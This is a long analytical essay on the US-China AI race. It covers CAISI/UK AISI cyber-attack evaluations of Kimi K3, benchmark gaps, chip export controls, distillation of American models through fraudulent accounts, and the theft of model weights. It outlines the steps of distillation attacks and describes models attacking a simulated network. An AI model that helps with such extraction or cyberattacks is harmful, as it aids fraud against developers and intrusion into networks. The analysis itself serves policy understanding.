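In July CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Kimi K3 together. Their main exercise was a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 computers, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that, on average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while two American models had done so in six and seven out of ten.

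The gap was larger on ExploitBench, where the top result is running any code on the target computer. The best American models achieved this on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, and Kimi K3 on none. In a simulation, Kimi K3 could still attack a small, poorly defended network by itself once someone had given it access. The simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so all the models might do worse against a real company.

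UK AISI and CAISI called the assessment preliminary. Their estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability is based only on ExploitBench, while the estimates for other models use several tests. They did not calculate how many months Kimi K3 was behind American models. Completing about half the steps does not mean it was about half as capable.

British researchers judged GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking as American models from four to seven months earlier, according to Duncan, compared with a lag of six to ten months the year before. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the new results are consistent with that estimate. The lag of Chinese models was therefore probably shrinking, even though the best American models could still do things that Kimi K3 could not do at all.

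### Whether CAISI is neutral

CAISI is awkwardly placed to compare American and Chinese models. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department, and Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models. In September 2025, NIST announced CAISI's first report on DeepSeek in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, which quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that "American AI dominates" and describes CAISI as a key part of efforts to advance American leadership in AI.

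The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda. It notes that CAISI's May 2026 graph shows China falling further behind, while an index from the private company Artificial Analysis shows a fairly steady gap.

CAISI says it committed to its set of tests in advance and did not select them based on the results. This rules out the most obvious way to cheat, which would be to run many tests and report only those that Chinese models failed. But CAISI could still have chosen fields where the American lead was already known to be large, and outsiders cannot check an unpublished test such as PortBench.

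The details mostly suggest that CAISI tested the Chinese models fairly. It reproduced one of DeepSeek's published results to check that it was running the model properly. For the mathematics tests in its GLM-5.2 report, it used a prompt supplied by Z.ai, without which scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower. It also reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven tests. An agency determined to embarrass Chinese companies could have left all of this out, and would probably not have put GLM-5.2 only four months behind in cybersecurity.

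Epoch's index independently supports CAISI's finding that DeepSeek V4 Pro is about level with GPT-5, scoring them 149.2 and 150. But it gives slightly higher scores to two other Chinese models from the same month, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1. If Kimi K2.6 represents China, Epoch's rule puts the country 5.2 months behind in late April. The scores are too close for certainty, but CAISI's estimate of eight months may be fair for DeepSeek and somewhat too long for China as a whole.

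### Why users see a smaller gap

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, by contrast, concluded that the gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed", as Tech Jack Solutions reports, and put the American lead at 2.7 per cent in March 2026. That lead was 39 rating points on Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

Arena's ratings work like those in chess. The chance that a user prefers the higher-rated model is:

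1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56

Users would choose the best American model over the best Chinese one about 56 times in 100, a small advantage that most people would not notice in a day's use.

The figure of 2.7 per cent has no such meaning, because the zero point of the ratings is arbitrary. The leading models were rated around 1,500. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's rating, the same 39-point gap would become 1.6 per cent, and users would still prefer the American model 56 per cent of the time. Percentages from other indices can also be hard to interpret. Bloomberg Intelligence, for example, calculated that the gap had shrunk from 9 per cent in May 2026 to 6 per cent in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). Converting that gap into months would require knowing how quickly the leader's score was rising.

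Arena's small gap and CAISI's large one can both be correct. Arena's users mostly ask for things that all good models can do, then vote for the answer they prefer. CAISI records whether a model completes tasks that many models fail. Arena's votes are more useful to a company that wants a chatbot, but performance on the hardest tasks matters more for assessing the risks of cyberattacks or automated AI research.

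Kimi K3 caused the same disagreement on a larger scale. It ranked above Claude Opus 4.8 in Arena's general ranking, and above every American model in building the visible part of websites. Axios responded with an article titled *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*

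The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (2026) gave Kimi K3 57 points, Claude Fable 5 60 and GPT-5.6 Sol 59. Using this index, scaling01 calculated that Kimi K3 was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind when compared with the nearest models, or 2.9 months behind when compared with trend lines. Estimates of its lag on the same day ranged from about one to six months, depending on the index and the method.

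scaling01 trusts Epoch's longer figure, and for general ability that seems right. Agents and short programming tasks made up 58 per cent of the Artificial Analysis index at the time, and these were among Kimi K3's strengths. Epoch estimates the difficulty of each test from the results, so its scores depend less on somebody's choice of weights. The Artificial Analysis index may still be a better guide to everyday usefulness.

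Chinese models are more competitive than their lag suggests because they are cheaper. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that in August 2026 Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 60 on the Artificial Analysis index at a cost of $0.68 per task, while Claude Opus 5 scored 63 at $2.34. A model that is slightly worse but much cheaper is a serious rival for market share. The lower price matters less if the first country to reach AGI gains a decisive advantage.

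### From July to December 2026

By mid-September, Kimi K3 had fallen from third to ninth on the Artificial Analysis index, behind new models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). In October, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 55 and took fourth place, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

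On 27 October Artificial Analysis introduced version 5 of its index, which removed three tests, added two and revised others. Kimi K3.1 Pro's score dropped to 46 because of these changes, not because the model had become worse. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 57. The gap between the best model overall and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. Artificial Analysis counted Kimi K3.1 Pro as open-weight, although Moonshot had not yet released its weights.

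By late November the gap was 18 points, with Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 scoring 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. About half of the 18 points came from the change of index, so comparing this gap with the 3 points between Fable 5 and Kimi K3 in July exaggerates how much further China fell behind. On the same version of the index, the gap grew from 12 points to 18, almost entirely because of Anthropic's new model.

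The wider gap may still be more accurate. Sixty per cent of version 5 is made up of tests with private questions or answers, which companies cannot easily train for, and CAISI had also found large gaps on such tests. Chinese models may have been further behind in the summer than the old version showed. The new mix of tests may also happen to suit American models, as the old one may have suited Chinese ones.

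Version 5 is little help in calculating a lag in months. Globaia notes that Artificial Analysis re-scored only the newest models, which leaves few older American models to match with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Globaia, which publishes a chart of the race since 2023, switched to Epoch's index for that reason. Raschka also warns that scores from different versions may reflect changes in the tests as well as in the models.

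Epoch's estimate, cited by Tom's Hardware, is probably the best recent measure of the lag in months. It puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. Tom's Hardware thinks the lag has grown since Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and could reach nine months as the United States tightens access to chips and American companies make their models harder to copy. Nine months is a forecast, though, and another strong Chinese release could quickly shorten the lag, as Kimi K3 did in July.

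In July, Rob Lee of the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training centre, told Duncan that a Chinese open-weight model would match Mythos by the end of the year. Summer projections by scaling01 gave 23 December for Moonshot and March 2027 for China as a whole. Kimi K3.1 Pro was far enough behind the leading American models in November that the earlier dates look optimistic.

Even an accurate estimate of the lag would not measure how many copies of a model each country can run. Within days of releasing Kimi K3, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers because it needed its computing capacity for existing customers. Fedasiuk told Duncan that if Chinese models kept improving, the race would shift from building frontier AI to deploying it.

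## What keeps the gap open: chips, distillation and theft

China has excellent AI researchers and plenty of electricity, but far fewer advanced chips than the United States. This shortage is probably the main reason its models are months behind, and copying American models is probably one reason they are not further behind. The United States can prolong its lead by keeping chips scarce in China, but can still lose it if someone copies or steals its models.

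### Why a laboratory needs so many chips

Laboratories use compute to train models, to run them for customers and to do experiments. Researchers have to test a new training method on a small model and then on larger ones, because a method that works at a small scale may fail at a large one. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), AI companies spend most of their compute on experiments. Even MiniMax and Zhipu, two Chinese companies that could learn much from others' work, spend far more on experiments than on their final training runs.

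A company short of chips therefore trains smaller models and tests fewer ideas for improving them. Anthropic argues that this disadvantage compounds, because more experiments lead to better algorithms, which get more out of every chip. If AI systems take over more of the research, the company that can run the most copies should gain the most. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

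### How much compute each country has

Analysts usually count compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. This estimate relies on customs records, so it presumably counts chips that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia as Malaysian. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* counts by owner instead, and estimates that Chinese companies held just over 5 per cent of AI compute at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Smuggled chips could make up a third of China's total, although Epoch's estimate of their number ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents.

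Nobody knows China's total compute with any precision. In April 2026 ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* put it at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, and a separate calculation, based on what Chinese models would need, gave nearly the same number, but ChinaTalk was confident only of the order of magnitude. The Russian site ServerNews reported in *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* that the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, later estimated 4.6 million, rising to 8.8 million in 2027, with about 65 per cent of that in American-designed chips. The institute thinks the United States has about 16 times as much compute as China, while Epoch's shares imply a ratio of about 7, and either would severely handicap China.

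China's own factories cannot make up the difference soon. Epoch AI compared the expected 2026 output of Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, with Nvidia's:

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Total H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |
| H100-equivalents per chip | 0.6 | 3.9 |

Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and each is much weaker, so its total output of computing power is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, and the American and Dutch governments have kept them out of China since 2019. Without them, Huawei's manufacturer can fit only about half as many transistors into the same area as Nvidia's manufacturer can.

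Memory is currently an even tighter limit. The best AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor very quickly, and China makes little of it. Epoch estimates that only 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips will use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. The rest will need stockpiled or smuggled supplies, or a slower kind of memory. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

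### How the export controls changed

Since 2022 the United States has repeatedly tightened its chip export controls after companies found ways around them. The first version restricted chips that combined high computing power with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, a chip with slower connections that it could legally sell to China. Amodei told ChinaTalk in 2025 that developers could work around the slower connections when training a model. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* describes how the US government switched to a measure called performance density in October 2023 and extended the controls to more countries. In December 2024 the government banned sales of high-bandwidth memory to China.

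The 2023 rules covered chips sold to Chinese companies in third countries, but left unclear whether those companies could rent chips there. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, and that data centres there sold computing time to China. In January 2025 Biden issued a rule that would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. In May, Trump's officials announced they would not enforce it, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.

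Trump then loosened the controls. In December 2025 he said Nvidia could sell China its H200, a more powerful chip than China could make in quantity, and a rule the next month let officials approve sales case by case. The Institute for Progress (2026) calculated that this could allow sales of up to a million chips, with about four times as much computing power as the chips China could make that year. But the Chinese government told its companies to hold off on buying them, to protect its own chip industry. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that the companies instead bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards, which are normally used for games and design and fall just within the legal limits.

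On 16 November 2026, Washington acted to restrict Chinese companies' renting of computing power abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that anyone supplying advanced chips to a foreign data centre now needs a licence if they know it will give a Chinese-owned company more computing power than roughly 760 H100s provide. Most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence.

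ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips provide about a fifth of China's compute, and a third of the compute it could use to train its most advanced models. In its model, each 10 per cent of that rented compute that the rule stops would delay China's compute supply by slightly more than a month by the end of 2028. Stopping 60 per cent would delay it by a little over six months, though the delay in what Chinese models can do would probably be shorter.

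The rule may stop much less than that. It exempts chips used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose videos on a social media app. Officials will have to decide how to check how the chips are used. The company that runs the two largest sites in Johor, Malaysia, gets 69 per cent of its revenue from a customer that ChinaTalk thinks is ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The rule also does not yet cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company could still rent chips there.

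### Whether the controls slow China down

Zhipu expected to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but fell behind schedule. Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* cites a Reuters source who said the new rule could push the release into 2027. Another source said Moonshot's major releases, now about six months apart, could be more than a year apart if the company lost all its overseas compute.

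These reports show how much Chinese developers rely on foreign chips, but they are weak evidence of the new rule's effects. The rule had been in force for only a week when Reuters reported the delay, and existing data centres have until 17 February 2027 to get permission. The estimate for Moonshot assumes a complete cut-off, which is unlikely.

Chinese developers have complained about the shortage for longer than that. Tang Jie, who heads Zhipu, has said the gap with American AI may be widening. An executive at a large Chinese cloud company, quoted by Anthropic, called the effect of supplying American chips "huge, really huge". These admissions deserve some weight, because executives need to impress customers and investors and so have a reason to play down a shortage. But they may also exaggerate it to get American chips or Chinese subsidies.

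Opponents of the controls argue that scarcity has made Chinese companies more efficient. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* partly supports this, describing how the companies changed the way they run models to get more out of limited hardware. Epoch AI doubts that this can close the gap, because American laboratories can read Chinese papers and adopt the same methods. If both sides become twice as efficient, a tenfold difference in compute is still tenfold. One Chinese AI leader quoted in eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* said that his colleagues were experts at optimising existing methods but lacked the risk-taking spirit to define the next ones.

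The argument that export controls push China toward self-sufficiency is more serious. Nvidia says that each chip it cannot sell to China adds to demand for Huawei's, and Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026). But Beijing discouraged purchases of Nvidia's H200 even after Washington allowed them, so selling chips does not seem to be enough to keep China dependent. China also began its campaign for a domestic chip industry years before the 2022 controls.

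In the meantime, pursuing self-sufficiency can slow the development of better models. SemiAnalysis reports that using Huawei chips delayed the training of a DeepSeek model. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) describes how Chinese companies must choose between using scarce resources to improve their models now and using them to become less vulnerable to sanctions later. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told Lin that he expects the gap with leading American models to widen in the near term, while China's industry gradually becomes harder to disrupt.

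Amodei accepted in 2025 that China would probably catch up in chips over 10 to 15 years, but thought the critical period would end by 2030. Epoch expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. Much of the case for export controls therefore depends on when AGI arrives. If it arrives by 2030, the controls are likely to have slowed China when it mattered most. If it takes until the 2040s, China may have its own chip industry, and the United States will have given up both sales and leverage.

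### How distillation works

Export controls do not stop a developer from learning from someone else's finished model. Distillation, as American laboratories describe it, works roughly as follows:

1. The developer opens a large number of accounts with the company whose model it wants to copy, often under false identities because the company does not serve China.
2. It uses software to send the model a huge number of questions or tasks, concentrating on the skills it wants, such as programming or using software tools.
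3. It records the answers and, if it can get them, the steps of reasoning that led to them.
4. It trains its own model to produce similar answers to similar questions.

The developer never sees the other model's weights. The method is like learning from a top student's worked solutions, which takes much less work than finding them oneself.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to exchange more than 16 million messages with Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* attributes over 13 million of these to MiniMax, which redirected questions to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. Anthropic says it identified Moonshot partly by matching details of the requests to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

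In September Anthropic named more companies and made a much larger claim about Alibaba. It attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to operators linked to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day, according to a news agency report carried by WDEZ. OpenAI has also said that it disrupted an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning, and linked some of the activity to people associated with Moonshot.

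Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3's improvement and credits changes to the model's design. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), a Global Times article, quotes Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who calls distillation a common industry technique and accuses Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". Developers do routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones, but that does not answer the charge that Chinese companies used fake accounts to distil a competitor's model. Anthropic itself holds most of the evidence for that charge.

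### How far copying can carry a follower

The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation closes about half of the gap between American and Chinese models, equivalent to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. Based on compute alone, researchers would expect China to be about 13 months behind, twice its actual lag of about six and a half. Distillation may not account for the whole difference. Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent and that Chinese laboratories have made innovations of their own.

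Distillation does not need an enormous amount of data. Epoch says that about 4 billion tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) were enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 into other models, and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. The results also depend on the size of the student, the model being trained. On a mathematics competition, R1 scored 80 per cent, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 73, and one with 1.5 billion scored 29. Epoch guesses that distillation cuts the compute a follower needs by several times, but less than tenfold.

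Overtaking a model by copying it is much harder. The follower trains on the leading model's answers, which reflect only what that model can already do, and it cannot collect them until it has access to the model. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview 15 weeks before the public could use a model of similar ability. If a rival then took three months to gather answers and train on them, it would finish more than six months behind Anthropic's own researchers. Laboratories can lengthen the delay by keeping their best models private or hiding the models' reasoning. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic strengthened its defences in October 2026.

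Copying can also leave a model weak in some areas. The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3 may be weak at advanced hacking because Claude's safeguards block such requests, which would have left few useful answers to copy. Models learn some kinds of reasoning mainly by trial and error, and a follower has to organise and pay for that training itself.

A company that is behind could still overtake the leader. If it catches up cheaply, it can spend what it saves on original research, and one large discovery might put it ahead. But it would have to make that discovery itself, with fewer chips than the leader has.

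### Stealing the weights

A thief who obtains a model's weights has the model itself, including abilities that the developer has blocked or never released. In 2024 RAND researchers published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which defines five levels of security by the strongest attacker each should be able to stop:

| Level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
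| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
| 5 | Those states' highest-priority operations |

The fifth level is the relevant one for AGI because a government that believed a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage would make stealing the model one of its highest priorities. RAND thought that protecting weights against such an operation would take years of work and help from governments.

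Anthropic adopted stricter security, roughly at RAND's third level, when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It said the measures should stop most criminal groups and corporate spies, but did not claim they would stop the most sophisticated states or insiders working for them.

If security cannot stop a determined state, the argument for racing has a serious problem, because a rival may get AGI sooner by stealing it. Suppose the United States would reach AGI in 2030 at a careful pace or in 2028 if it hurried, and China would need until 2031 to build its own. If China could steal the weights within a month, hurrying would give China AGI in 2028 instead of 2030, and the United States would have given up two years of safety work for a one-month lead. With good security, hurrying would extend the American lead from one year to three.

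A stolen model is less valuable to a country without enough chips. ChinaTalk notes that a stolen model still needs compute to run at scale, so China could run fewer copies than the United States could. The stolen model would also lack any later improvements. Amodei made a related point in 2025, when he said that chips worried him more than rented compute because a country with enough of them can make "model after model". Chip controls therefore limit the damage from theft, but they may also encourage it, since a country that cannot train a model has more reason to steal one.

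US policy has paid less attention to model weights than to chips. Biden's 2025 rule would have placed export controls on the weights of advanced models, but the November 2026 rule removed them, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Controls on legal exports would not have stopped a thief, so their removal matters less than the laboratories' own security.

### Talent, electricity and data

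Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, concluded in December 2026 that China's advantages in areas other than chips don't matter much at the frontier. Qian examined three versions of the claim that China will catch up despite having fewer chips because it has more of everything else.

On talent, she cites research showing that of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. People of Chinese origin made up 35.7 per cent of the top AI researchers in the United States. Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones, and DeepSeek had a twentieth as many staff as Anthropic at the end of 2025.

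*AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up* (Rosen, 2026) cites a Stanford finding that is more worrying for the United States. The number of AI scholars moving to the country had fallen by 89 per cent since 2017. This is compatible with Qian's figure, which describes people who had already moved, whereas Stanford's describes new arrivals. If few people leave and few arrive, the American workforce stays strong for several years and then weakens. Talent could therefore help China considerably by the late 2030s but make little difference to a race that ends in 2030.

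China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. Qian replies that industry uses almost two-thirds of it and that China has less electricity per person. The per-person figure seems irrelevant, since a data centre needs a large supply in one place. Her better argument is that electricity cannot replace chips. Cheap power helps China run less efficient chips, and Huawei makes up for its weaker chips by connecting 384 in one system, where Nvidia connects 72 of its own. But Huawei still has to make all those chips, and its supply of memory limits how many it can make. Electricity would become a real advantage if China solved its chip problem while American companies struggled to get enough power.

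American and Chinese developers train their models mostly on the same, largely Western, internet, because Chinese makes up only about 1.1 per cent of web content. The claim that China has an advantage in data rests largely on its surveillance system and its huge internet companies. But China's large platforms block outsiders from collecting their content, and its companies have little reason to share data with each other.

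General text has also become less important for training. Qian cites an estimate that the first stage of training, in which a model learns from such text, fell from 67 per cent of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 to a projected 7 per cent in late 2026. In the same estimate, the later stages, which teach particular skills, rose from about 5 per cent to 55 per cent. These stages need specially made tasks and examples, some of which Chinese laboratories still buy. Recordings from street cameras might help with surveillance or robots, but they are a poor way to teach a model to do research.

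China could perhaps narrow the gap faster by concentrating the chips it already has. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* points out that progress depends on how much compute a single project can use, and that America's compute is divided among several competing companies. In its scenario, China has 15 per cent of the world's AI compute and puts two-thirds of it into one national project. That project would have 10 per cent of the world's compute, against 15 to 20 per cent for the leading American company, a far smaller gap than the one between the two countries. Epoch's newer estimates put China's share lower than the scenario does, and the largest Chinese data centres are still small. Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Alibaba, ByteDance and the others would also have to give up chips they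 need for their own customers, which they would be unlikely to do unless the government made AGI a national priority.

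## Whether China is trying to reach AGI first

Several leading Chinese AI companies say they want to build AGI. The Chinese government has announced no project to do so, and most of its AI policy is meant to get the technology into factories, hospitals and offices. Ministries and local governments turn the leadership's slogans into budgets, and they sometimes apply the term AGI to ordinary projects. One group's goals are weak evidence of what the others want.

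### The party leadership

In May 2017 Google's AlphaGo program beat China's best player of the board game Go. Chinese commentators call this a "Sputnik moment", according to *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a chapter by the USCC, the commission that advises Congress on relations with China. Two months after the match, China's State Council published its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. But the government spent only $300 million on its "AI megaproject", spread over dozens of small research projects, according to ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a staged debate from early 2025 between a believer in a Chinese AGI race and a sceptic.

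The "AI Plus" programme of August 2025 sets numerical targets for the use of AI. AI agents and smart devices are supposed to reach 70 per cent penetration by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. According to a Foreign Policy article, summarised by the Azerbaijani site Minval, nobody outside the government knows exactly what these percentages measure. A factory with one smart camera might or might not count. In January 2026 the government added a goal of 1,000 industrial AI agents by 2027, which, like the earlier targets, China could meet without AGI.

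In his April 2026 testimony to Congress, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Kyle Chan likewise says that Chinese policymakers want a general-purpose technology that improves many industries, rather than AGI (Chan, 2026). He describes China as also racing to make models more efficient, to get more people to use them and to put AI into robots and other machines. A shortage of chips and capital pushes Chinese companies in this direction too, so their present priorities may partly reflect what they have the resources to do.

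China's leaders have used a phrase, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, that can mean either AGI or "general-purpose AI". The Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, called for its development in spring 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out. ChinaTalk's sceptic cites a later article in the party newspaper People's Daily, which explained the phrase by contrasting general-purpose systems with specialised ones. That explanation seems to describe a chatbot more than a machine that can do all mental work.

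The phrase appeared again in March 2026, in the 15th Five-Year Plan. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. The plan says China will "explore development paths" for AGI. A forum post, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, observes that the mention takes up less than half a sentence in 140 pages, and suggests that the drafters did not understand what they were writing about. They may also have wanted to keep their options open. By contrast, Chan notes that the same plan calls for "extraordinary measures" on semiconductors.

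Beijing's decision to discourage purchases of Nvidia's H200 chips is probably better evidence of its intentions than the terms it uses. A government that expected AGI to decide the balance of power by 2028 would surely have let the purchases go ahead. The decision makes more sense if Chinese leaders expect a contest lasting decades, although they could be wrong about that and change their minds.

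### Ministries and local governments

After the Politburo's statement, China's industry ministry made AGI a focus of a funding round, alongside humanoid robots and the metaverse. The projects it described were to have data centres with 1,024 chips by 2025. Even if these were Nvidia H100s, they would take nearly eight years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law.

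Beijing, Anhui and Guangdong have announced their own AGI initiatives. ChinaTalk's believer sees these as a real change because they pool computing power and support research beyond language models. The sceptic replies that their details mostly concern health care, government services, city management and self-driving cars.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, takes the opposing view. Its report on AI in Wuhan lists the national government among those that share DeepSeek's goal of AGI, and concludes that China and the United States are racing to build it. CSET's report on embodied AI, which learns by acting in a physical or simulated environment, adds that Chinese researchers have a broader idea of how to reach AGI than most American companies do. National and local governments support this work. An analyst who looks only for giant language models could therefore miss a Chinese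 attempt at AGI. But local governments may subsidise robots only because they want more robot factories, and China already installs more industrial robots each year than the rest of the world combined.

Chinese regulators have also been willing to slow companies down. Baidu demonstrated its Ernie chatbot in March 2023 and waited months for permission to release it to the public. According to the USCC chapter, companies must prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions for their models, plus 5,000 to 10,000 that the models must refuse to answer. About half of the questions to be refused concern political ideology and criticism of the party. These rules restrict what chatbots tell the public, so they would not necessarily delay a secret research project.

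### The companies

The companies are much more direct about pursuing AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that "our destination is AGI". Yang Zhilin, who runs Moonshot, called AGI the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, calls AGI his company's ultimate goal and defines it as AI that can perform more than 80 per cent of human capabilities. His reason is commercial. He argues that AGI would create the world's largest industry because wages make up about half of the world's economic output.

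Baidu's Robin Li, however, said that the best AI was far from AGI and that nobody yet knew how to get there. Chinese companies' spending also lags behind their ambitions. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026, an average of more than $160 billion each.

By 2026 some Chinese companies had moved on to AI that improves itself. Tang Jie of Z.ai told employees in July that the company would spend two years on this under the name "Touch High Project", according to a Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint (2026). He also promised billions of dollars for safety, including research into how AI makes decisions. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist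 considers self-improvement a very plain idea. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously, but not yet superintelligence.

These plans are good evidence that companies are racing each other. The American effort is also led mostly by companies, so the lack of a Chinese state project does not make the race one-sided. A Chinese company could reach AGI first without a government plan, and the government could then take control of the system.

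### Signs of a state race

Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, wrote in an article published on 13 September 2026 that AI was the core engine of a new technological revolution and the main battleground of the rivalry with the United States. He warned of threats to party rule, infrastructure and the armed forces. Prothom Alo's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report, adds that he named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as possible dangers to Chinese computer systems.

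The article shows that a senior security official sees AI as central to national power, but not that he wants AGI, and his examples concern hacking. Beijing's response to Anthropic's announcement of Mythos is more revealing. The government was alarmed and pushed Chinese companies to match the model, and in August Z.ai said that it had. A government without an AGI project can evidently still push its companies towards the frontier when a particular ability alarms it.

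Chan himself uses the phrase "Manhattan Project-like" for China's effort to make its own chips. The USCC chapter cites an estimate that state-led investment in semiconductors passed $150 billion between 2014 and early 2024, before a new fund raised another $47.5 billion. More chips would help a Chinese AGI project, but China also needs them for phones, cars and weapons, and it would want protection from American sanctions whether or not it was pursuing AGI.

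Most of the leading Chinese companies also give away their models' weights. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) explains that this makes commercial sense because free models attract users, whose improvements attract more users. People had built over 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models by March 2026. Releasing weights would be an odd policy for a government that wanted sole possession of the most powerful AI, although the government could change the policy once a model seemed valuable enough to keep.

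### The commission's Manhattan Project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) used the first recommendation in its annual report to ask Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The program would include multiyear contracts for AI and data centre companies, and the defence secretary would give the project's suppliers the highest priority rating for national defence orders.

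The chapter on technology gives plenty of evidence that China wants to be strong in AI, including the 2017 plan, subsidies for chips, a national network of data centres and military uses of AI. It also covers the national programme that built China's atomic bomb by 1964, which gave the party experience of concentrating resources on one goal.

Critics found no evidence in the report that China was doing the same for AGI. The report runs to almost 800 pages and mentions AGI only in connection with the recommendation. Some of its evidence suggests that China's AI effort was scattered. About 50 Chinese companies were developing AI models in June 2024, and Robin Li complained that so many models were wasting computing power. Most of the government's investment funds fell short of their goals.

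The critics also doubted the commission's technical knowledge. The chapter refers to a product called "ChatGPT-3", which never existed. It defines AGI as systems "as good as or better than" people in all cognitive domains, but then adds that they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. Those are different targets, and a government funding a crash programme would need to know which one the programme was meant to reach.

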